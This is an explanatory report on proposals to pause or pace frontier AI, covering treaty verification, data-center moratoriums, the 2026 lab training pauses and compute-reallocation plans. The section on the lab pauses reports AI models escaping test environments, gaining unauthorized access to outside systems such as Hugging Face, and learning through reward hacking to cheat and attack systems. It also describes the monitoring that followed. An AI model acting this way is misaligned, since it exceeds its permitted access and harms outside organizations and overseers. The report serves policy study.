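This is more compute than GPT-4's training took and 34 times the treaty's limit. Searches for buildings alone could therefore enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP fairly well, unless the violator hid the site or had much more than 100 days to train. They could not enforce the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. To catch training runs too small to find this way, the treaty depends on sales records, whistleblowers and each government searching honestly. Scher and colleagues concede that a determined government could undermine its search at home, so they want foreign inspectors and intelligence services to check it.

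Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

If the tracking of new chips works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty takes effect. Every year of construction before then adds to the stock they must search and to the number of chips a country could already have set aside.

### Objections and the authors' replies

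**Intrusiveness.** A system that monitors data centers and tracks researchers might help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse it, but argue that the present course is worse because, if a company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also cite precedents, such as the two federal inspectors stationed at every American commercial nuclear plant, and suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency.

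This reply is most persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts that would compare the treaty with the present and see new surveillance with little gain.

The research ban also has a legal problem. American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, and Scher considers this a precedent for the ban. But the government dropped its main court case on the rule in 1979, before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates free speech.

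Armed forces and intelligence agencies run their own data centers and do not want foreign visitors. The treaty therefore allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, which Scher and colleagues admit other countries may see as unfair. Barnett says that rivals could instead use satellite images, power infrastructure and chip purchase records, which he thinks might partly solve the problem. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. However, AI chips are mostly in private hands, unlike the weapons those inspections covered, and businesses use the same chips for many harmless purposes.

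Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. But leaders who take the danger seriously can still doubt that the other side will comply.

The economic stakes are also much larger than in earlier agreements. Scher compares Nvidia's $4 trillion stock-market value with the roughly $10 billion market for the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because it sets a company's value against a market's size, but the gap would be large on any measure.

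Scher names small data centers and the research ban as the hardest parts of the treaty to verify, and expects both to become harder while governments wait for political will, because chips will spread and AI systems may take over much of the research. Inspectors would then have to monitor models as well as a few thousand people. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously able to do this research, so governments could safely let them run. Governments that signed the treaty later would have to make that judgment again for the more capable models trained since.

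## Bills to halt data-center construction

No government has adopted anything like MIRI's treaty, but in 2026 American politicians took up a simpler measure, a halt to building data centers. Two matching bills in Congress would impose one nationwide. New York and Texas ordered partial halts, and voters in nine states approved local limits in November. Some supporters describe a building halt as a pause on AI, although companies could keep training on the clusters they already have.

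### The federal bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S.4214) on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House bill with the same terms (H.R.9442) on June 24.

The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that cool their hardware with liquid. These physical criteria cover buildings equipped for AI chips, regardless of their owners' stated purpose. A rack of 72 chips at Colossus 2 draws well over 100 kilowatts.

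From the day it became law, the bill would prohibit starting or continuing "the construction or upgrading" of a covered site, so work on half-finished campuses would have to stop. The bill does not define upgrading, and its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so the ban could extend to replacing old chips with new ones.

The halt has no end date. To end it under the bill's terms, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that the federal government approves AI products before release and that workers share in the economic gains. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centers do not raise power bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that they create union jobs and have the consent of nearby communities. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. It would be hard to show that any law "ensures" all this, but a later Congress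 could lift the halt with an ordinary law even without meeting these conditions.

The bill also bans exporting chips and other computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, if the hardware is for AI data centers or for training or running models at scale. Probably no country has such laws, so at first the ban would cover nearly all exports of hardware for AI. If the ban on upgrades also covered new chips, companies would have few places left to install them legally. Factories could still make chips and companies could store them, which would create a compute overhang.

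The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The reports would have to cover finances, water, electricity, emissions, noise and jobs, but not the number of chips or what they compute. Analysts could estimate the number of chips from the electricity figures, but an inspector would need much more information to enforce a training limit.

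When Sanders announced the bill, the Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS News, 2026). Both versions were still in committee at the end of August (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). They expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

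### AI risk, power bills and jobs

The bill's findings are mostly about AI itself. They quote the 2023 letter's demand for a six-month pause, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and a call to prohibit superintelligence. Six of the ten warnings at the start concern jobs, and only one concerns a data center's electricity use. Household power bills appear only later, among the conditions for ending the halt.

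The bill's sponsors emphasize different concerns. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called it a reasonable pause to AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office began its announcement with government surveillance and sexual deepfakes (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). André Carson of Indiana, a cosponsor, spoke of grocery, gas and housing costs and described the measure as a pause on new data centers, not on AI (*Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill*, 2026).

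Local opposition is closer to Carson's version. Tran (2026), *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, finds that the most pressing complaint is the cost of electricity. The independent monitor of PJM, the Mid-Atlantic grid operator, attributed $9.3 billion, or 70%, of one year's price increases to demand from data centers. Tran converts this to $300 to $400 per household, but this assumes that households pay the whole increase, and businesses also buy electricity. Some analysts partly blame PJM's forecasts and market rules.

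Data centers use little water nationally, but their use can matter a great deal locally. Residents near a Meta site in Georgia, for example, reported that their wells ran dry or became contaminated. Data centers also create few permanent jobs. According to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026), Oracle representatives have said the Abilene campus will provide 1,000, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100.

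These concerns won support for a halt from many people who had never heard of the 2023 letter. But their alliance with people worried about superintelligence might not last. Seven of the companies building or using these sites have signed a nonbinding White House compact to pay for the power plants and transmission lines they need. If the companies kept that promise, many people worried about their power bills might drop their opposition, even though the promise would do nothing to address concerns about superintelligence.

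### Maine, New York and Texas

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026).

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said in May that she was not considering a "flat-out moratorium." In June the legislature passed one for sites of 20 MW or more, and in July she ordered a milder pause on state environmental permits for data centers that can use at least 50 MW. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* notes that the order exempts research and medical facilities and projects whose applications were already complete, and does not cover local permits. Hochul describes the pause as lasting a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has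 no fixed deadline and runs until the state finishes an environmental review.

The technology trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, first said twelve months was far too long. By October it supported Hochul's approach over the legislature's bill, according to *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (WXXI News, 2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was on its way to Hochul's desk in early December. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

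Texas had two pauses. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting for grid connections. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by suspending approvals to switch on data centers of 75 MW or more. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audit was finished. The agency resumed on November 16, before ERCOT had published any findings, and the first permit it then issued apparently went to SpaceX. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause.

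Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings at Abilene began running around November 1, during that pause. The buildings may already have had approval or their own power supply, or the estimate may be too early.

| Measure | Sites affected | What it stops | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Used for AI at scale, or above 20 MW and equipped for AI | Construction and upgrades | In committee at the end of August |
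| New York order | 50 MW or more | State environmental permits | In force |
| New York bill | 20 MW or more | New data centers | Awaiting the governor's decision |
| Texas grid pause | 75 MW or more | Approvals to switch on | Apparently in force on November 28 |
| Texas permit pause | Data centers under audit | Environmental permits | Ended November 16 |
| Local caps of November 2026 | Typically above 25 MW | Larger sites in one municipality | Approved by voters |

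### The November 2026 elections

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. About half of the measures were in Ohio. Towns and counties in at least 14 states had already passed moratoriums by April.

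The count of 41 needs some care because The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) takes its results from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker that includes bans, power caps, zoning votes and advisory questions. Despite its headline, the article reports only that at least six localities voted for outright bans. The most common measure was a power cap, and some limits last just 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says the industry outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, but the figure comes from Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the projects.

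Candidates who opposed data centers also did well. Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium, defeated Abbott in Texas and takes office on January 19. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers."

It is hard to know how much the issue contributed. CBS News' *Hinojosa defeats Abbott, makes history as Texas' first Democratic governor in decades* (2026) describes a campaign about affordability and schools, with data centers as one of several disputes. In New York, voters backed Hochul's pause by two to one in a Siena University poll, but only 2% of likely voters in a Quinnipiac University poll called AI data centers their most important issue. The local measures also concerned buildings, land and electricity, so the results do not show whether those voters want to stop AI training.

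### What a building halt leaves running

Epoch AI's capacity estimates show how much compute installed chips could still provide for training if construction stopped. The table assumes that one training run uses all the chips at a site for 100 days at 40% utilization, and compares the run's total compute with Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Hardware already in place | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
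|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 276,000 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2 times |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 7 times |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 10 times |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | about 20 million | 6.8 × 10²⁸ | about 140 times |

The last row excludes chips sold in 2026, which would more than double the figure. But many of these chips are used to serve customers, and no developer could use them all in one training run.

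If building had stopped at the end of November 2026, SpaceX could still have trained a model with ten times Grok 4's compute, and repeated the run every 100 days. But if the compute of the largest runs kept doubling about every six months, as it did between GPT-4 and Grok 4, those runs would need all of Colossus 2 for 100 days by about spring 2027. To continue that growth, developers would then have to train for longer, link several sites or find better methods. This projection rests on compute estimates for two runs, and some unpublished runs may already be larger than Grok 4. It suggests that a building halt would slow the growth of frontier training runs but would not stop them.

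Companies would also have to divide a fixed stock of chips between training and a growing number of customers, which could leave less for training. Existing sites would become more valuable, and National Law Review reports early market commentary that local limits may already be allowing site owners to charge higher rents.

How strongly a halt affects future compute depends on two details. One is whether it stops projects under construction. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that Texas has about 25 GW of these projects. At 730,000 H100s per gigawatt, they could hold about 18 million H100s, nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Developers may never finish some of the projects, and not all are for AI. The federal bill would stop projects under construction, but according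 to an investor quoted in the article, Hinojosa said in an interview that her moratorium would apply only to new permits.

The effect of a construction halt also depends on whether owners may replace their chips. At the current yearly gain in energy efficiency, a site could roughly double its compute in two years without using more power by replacing all its hardware, so a limit on megawatts would not prevent this growth.

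Power limits also allow smaller sites. A site just below a 25 MW cap could hold about 18,000 H100s and repeat GPT-4's training run in about five weeks. One just below New York's 50 MW limit could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 81 days.

### Krueger's argument for targeting chips

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, and helped propose the "hardwired" pause in October. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues that a moratorium on buildings is not enough and that Congress should pause AI development itself, because it is driving the data-center boom. He reads the elections as support for this and also cites separate polls in which Americans favor a pause on AI. The polls are better evidence for his claim than the local votes.

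His practical argument is that AI development depends on chips, which are extremely hard to make. Under the hardwired pause, new chips could run only approved models. New data centers would then add no training capacity, and the new chips would be useless for training even if stolen or smuggled. He also wants to replace existing chips, which a construction halt would not affect.

Krueger's plan would do more to limit training, but many more parties would have to agree to it. A governor can hold back permits within one state by executive order, while changing what the world's chip factories make would require several governments and the industry to cooperate.

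In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. After the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause on advanced AI development should be at the top of the Democratic Party's agenda.

### Objections and replies

The Trump administration treats fast construction as a matter of economic competition and national security, and a halt in the United States would not bind Chinese developers. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing down, but both made their support conditional on other countries doing the same. The bill would start the halt immediately, whatever other countries did.

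Supporters can answer that the bill would also cut off China's supply of American chips, and that the United States starts far ahead in compute. At Huawei's planned output for 2026, China would need more than ten years to match the compute the United States had at the end of 2025. But Huawei's output may grow, American chips will age, and Chinese developers could gain ground through better methods.

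Tech:NYC warned that Hochul's order would send investment elsewhere. This is plausible when only one state halts construction, since xAI put gas turbines for its Memphis site just across the border in Mississippi. A national halt would prevent moves between states, and the bill's export ban is meant to keep companies from building abroad with American chips. The ban would not stop them from renting capacity that already exists overseas.

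**A poor substitute for oversight.** Hochul's opponent, Bruce Blakeman, asked what she had been doing for the past four years if she still needed time to work out rules. This criticism applies more strongly to the federal bill. It would require no safety test of any model trained during the halt, even a dangerous one trained at Abilene, because federal approval of AI products is only a condition for ending the halt.

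The sponsors can reply that the halt would give AI companies a reason to accept regulation, since they could not expand until Congress passed it. That incentive would be strongest for companies short of compute. SpaceX, which earns billions of dollars by renting out its existing sites, might profit from the shortage and have little reason to end it.

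## The 2026 lab pauses and proposals to reallocate compute

In the summer of 2026, while legislators argued about data centers, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training after their models had broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI halted training again in September. Each halt lasted days or weeks. Researchers outside the companies then proposed slowing development for longer by letting companies keep all their chips but limiting the share they could use to build better models.

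### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In RL, a model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Because the model is already acting at this stage, it can do damage before its developer has finished building it.

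OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its second reason for slowing down was that it had concluded on August 7 that Astra, its next flagship model, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. OpenAI told the White House that it would delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

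OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It restarted the run on August 28 and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1 (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

Much of OpenAI's compute stayed in use in the meantime for smaller training runs, other research and customer products. The company also shifted resources toward safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and moved safety work to the hardened systems first. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

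OpenAI did not say how many chips stood idle. Its Abilene site, where Epoch AI estimated 509,000 H100-equivalents in mid-June, shows how much compute two weeks can represent. If OpenAI had idled all of them, at 40% utilization it would have given up:

509,000 × 989 trillion × 1.21 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about half the compute used to train Grok 4, or enough for more than eleven GPT-4 training runs. The actual loss was probably far smaller, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work.

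The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal inference of its frontier models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI kept some chips in use during the pause by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

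### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic reported on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident. In response, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are sets of tasks and the software that scores them, for several weeks. By August 31 most RL had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

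According to Fortune (2026), both companies have pointed to these environments as a source of the problem. If a model can earn a high score by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. To test how far this goes, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organizations' systems. Several public Claude models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

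Anthropic had slowed some work before the July incidents. In April it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. In a separate security effort that began the same month, it reassigned about 150 product engineers, and product teams stopped developing most new features. These measures redirected staff, and Anthropic did not say how much compute they freed.

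### Short pauses and continued construction

*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a LessWrong commentary, describes both companies as pausing only the parts of their work they could not trust, far short of the pause PauseAI wants. OpenAI's two dated pauses total 25 days, about a seventh of the six months the 2023 letter asked for. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks a fixed delay is the wrong measure. She argues that pacing means giving labs enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

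The companies acted on what their models had done or might be able to do and did not use a compute threshold. No other company or government had to agree. But the public learned about the pauses from the companies themselves, and OpenAI's announcement described its two-week pause in the past tense.

Neither company mentioned construction plans in its account of the summer pauses, and building continued. Oracle delivered the fifth and sixth buildings at Abilene between about May and September 10, a period that includes OpenAI's August pause. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the major companies kept investing heavily even as their leaders endorsed pacing. OpenAI may therefore have had more chips when it restarted its largest run than when it paused it.

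### The employee letter and Amodei's essay

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within one company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the whole field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. Its summer pause was pacing within one company, while *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by employees of the leading labs, asked for pacing across the field.

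A letter published in late July had 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they did not think any lab could risk slowing down alone.

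The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* strongly endorsed the letter and read it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter includes no compute limit, date or measure of pace, and Fortune (2026) called the wording slightly vague. A vague request was probably easier for employees of rival companies to sign, but it left governments with nothing to enforce.

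Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before models reach critical capabilities.

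His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

The steps Amodei lists do not include a limit in FLOP or a share of chips, and the chip controls he supports are aimed at China.

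In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Mandatory speed limits would go well beyond what any company did that summer.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help preserve its lead, but Amodei's call for binding legislation partly addresses the objection to self-regulation.

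### From a full stop to a limit on research

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, tried in August to turn the employees' request into rules. Its *How to pace the US frontier* offers options of increasing difficulty.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave any excess idle. Companies could prepare by generating training data in advance, and human researchers could still find more efficient ways to run models, but frontier training would stop.

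A milder version would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. It would also bar them from training on customer data or buying data generated by other companies' AI, because they could otherwise use customers to do their research.

Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from work done with the safety share. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it if the arrangement works.

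Instead of setting shares, the government could bar companies from using any model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. The AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk ideal, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by independent assessors. This option would also be the hardest to carry out well, because companies would pressure the assessors and nobody can directly measure such a risk.

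### How compute disclosure would work

Rules about shares of compute only work if someone can check how a company uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published for the AI Futures Project on November 18, contains a more detailed plan.

The company logs every job on its chips, including the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the number of chip-hours. For inference, it also records whether the results feed into training.

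The company converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the jobs using both AI and human reviewers. Work counts as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes training better models, experiments on algorithms and data, and the internal inference that supports them. The company also estimates how much compute was idle.

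**Audited disclosure.** The company regularly publishes the share of compute in each category, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

**A cap.** The company limits the share used for capability research and moves the rest to customers, safeguards and safety research.

Sastry and colleagues had already included checks on allocation in their 2024 account of how governments could use compute, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. Larsen and Dean add a common set of categories that competitors could compare.

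Their example shows how a cap would change a company's compute use. The last two columns apply it to a hypothetical company with a million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Abilene had in late November.

| Use of compute | Before | After | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% | 640,000 | 190,000 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 190,000 | 510,000 |
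| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Safety and other non-capability research | 4% | 11% | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 70,000 | 70,000 |

The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%. Capability research would lose 70% of its chips, and the company would have 2.7 times as many chips for serving customers. Larsen and Dean put the total for capabilities after the change at 20%, one point more than the research share, probably because they also count customer traffic that the company trains on.

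A cap on research would affect many more chips than a compute threshold. If the company in the example used less than a quarter of its research compute for the final training run, as Ostrovsky reported for OpenAI, a ban on that run would affect fewer than 160,000 of its 640,000 research chips. The rest could keep running experiments.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean very rapid progress once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they say governments should use it to prepare something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

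### The Institute for Progress's conditional version

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would reallocate compute only if a company crossed a risk threshold for automated AI research. Analysts would first specify which kinds of this research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The government would then give any company that crossed one incentives to move staff and compute from that work to serving customers, developing new applications or doing research that makes further automation safer.

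IFP considers this conditional approach justified because the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If progress stays on its present course, the thresholds might never apply and companies would lose nothing.

Larsen and Dean's cap would start in January 2027, before anyone knew whether it was necessary, but a threshold that officials set after the acceleration had begun could come too late. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide if capabilities kept growing exponentially. It therefore wants the government to prepare now, for example by building a data center whose activity outsiders can fully verify and by giving the federal office that tests AI models at least $84 million a year.

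The two plans also differ on incentives and scope. Larsen and Dean want companies to cut research by a known amount, while IFP says paced automated research might still improve models much faster than they improve today.

IFP also wants more data centers and electricity. It warns that without a considered approach to pacing, politicians may adopt worse measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. Under IFP's proposal, a company could build as much as it liked, because the restriction applies to particular uses of the chips.

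### Does customer demand make slowing cheaper?

The AI Futures Project argues that companies can keep earning money if they move compute from research to customers. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX for capacity at the Memphis sites is some evidence of strong demand, since it suggests that the company could not meet its needs with the hardware it already had. But Anthropic may also use that capacity for research, so the contract does not show how much more inference customers would buy.

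They would have to buy much more. The table starts from the 19% share in Larsen and Dean's example and shows how far the average price of inference could fall before the company stopped earning more than it does now.

| Rule | Share serving customers | Inference to sell, compared with now | Price fall that leaves revenue unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean's example | 51% | 2.7 times | 63% |
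| August proposal with a 70% minimum | 70% | 3.7 times | 73% |
| August proposal for a full pause | 100% | 5.3 times | 81% |

Under the mildest rule, the company would earn more as long as prices fell by less than 63%. A smaller drop than that is plausible if customers are currently short of capacity, but less plausible if every leading company moved its chips to inference in the same month, because prices would fall for all of them. The stricter rules would require far more customers, and some chips might go unused.

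The companies' income also depends on keeping their models competitive. A company that slowed alone would still have plenty of inference to sell, but its customers could move to a rival's newer model. Slowing together would therefore cost the companies much less revenue than slowing alone. A rule for every American company would reduce the problem, though it would not cover Chinese developers.

The 2026 pauses were too short to show how customers would react, so they do not settle the question. OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and continued its work for customers. The company would also lose research under a cap, and selling more of the old models would not make up for the value investors expected from better ones when they paid for gigawatt sites.

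### Revenue pays for more chips

A cap on the percentage of compute used for research does not limit the number of chips. The company would earn money from customers, buy more hardware and use the same share of a larger total for research. The table continues the example and assumes that the company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the growth rate Epoch AI found for raw computing capacity.

| Months after the cap starts | All chips | Research chips with no cap | With a 19% share | With a 15% share |
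|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 640,000 | 190,000 | 150,000 |
| 6 | 1.6 million | 1.0 million | 310,000 | 240,000 |
| 12 | 2.6 million | 1.7 million | 490,000 | 390,000 |
| 18 | 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 800,000 | 630,000 |

With a 19% share, the company would be back to its original 640,000 research chips after about 15 months, and with 15% after about 18 months, though it would still have far fewer than without a cap. A fixed share sets research compute back by a fixed interval, after which it grows as fast as before. That interval is comparable to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay, but this arithmetic leaves out people and methods, which also affect progress.

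A faster buildout would shorten the interval. The world's largest site has doubled about every seven months, and at that rate a company with a 19% share would recover its original research compute in about a year. Regulators could lower the percentage over time, and the AI Futures Project proposed in August that they adjust the required shares as they measured capabilities. Regulators could also cap the number of chips used for research, which would remove the link between sales and research but be harder on growing companies.

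### Disputed categories, access and legal powers

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research, since most projects will probably involve both. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI improved the models that score behavior during training so that they would better detect unsafe actions. Better scoring can also produce a more capable model, so under Larsen and Dean's broad definition this work might count against the cap and compete with experiments aimed only at performance.

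A narrower definition would protect safety research but let companies relabel their other work. Larsen and Dean accept that they cannot draw a sharp boundary. They argue that the exact definition matters little as long as a company cannot use compute outside the cap to make large capability gains. Auditors would then have to judge the likely results of research, which is much harder than counting chip-hours.

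The auditors would also need to see nearly every job a company runs. Companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. Compute disclosure would create the same conflict, because a log of every job would reveal much of a company's research strategy.

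The August proposal also assumes that the US government could require companies to slow down now, with little preparation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no existing law explicitly mentions compute allocation or frontier training runs, and that passing a new one would take too long.

The government has used other powers over these companies. It forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those orders restricted who could use finished models, so a company could obey them and still use every available chip to train its next model.

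## Plan A and the growth of compute during a pause

On July 9, 2026, a month before it proposed rules for American companies, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others. It is a plan for the United States and China to slow down together. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Like MIRI's treaty, Plan A would allow new chips to run existing models, but it would also use them to train better ones.

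### Dates and rules

Under Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's outline by hardlyworking1, each country first publicly declares its compute, and the whole world stops training new models for a time, probably under a system that limits chips to inference. Training resumes after long negotiations. AI then improves under supervision until about 2035, when it matches the best human experts at almost every task and the main pause begins.

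Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, summarizes the rules for the pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers may train only in audited clusters. Companies must also make their research transparent, and in the strictest version they publish training code and algorithms but keep model weights secret.

According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. The rest could still be a large amount of compute. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents,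 about the size of Colossus 2 in late November 2026.

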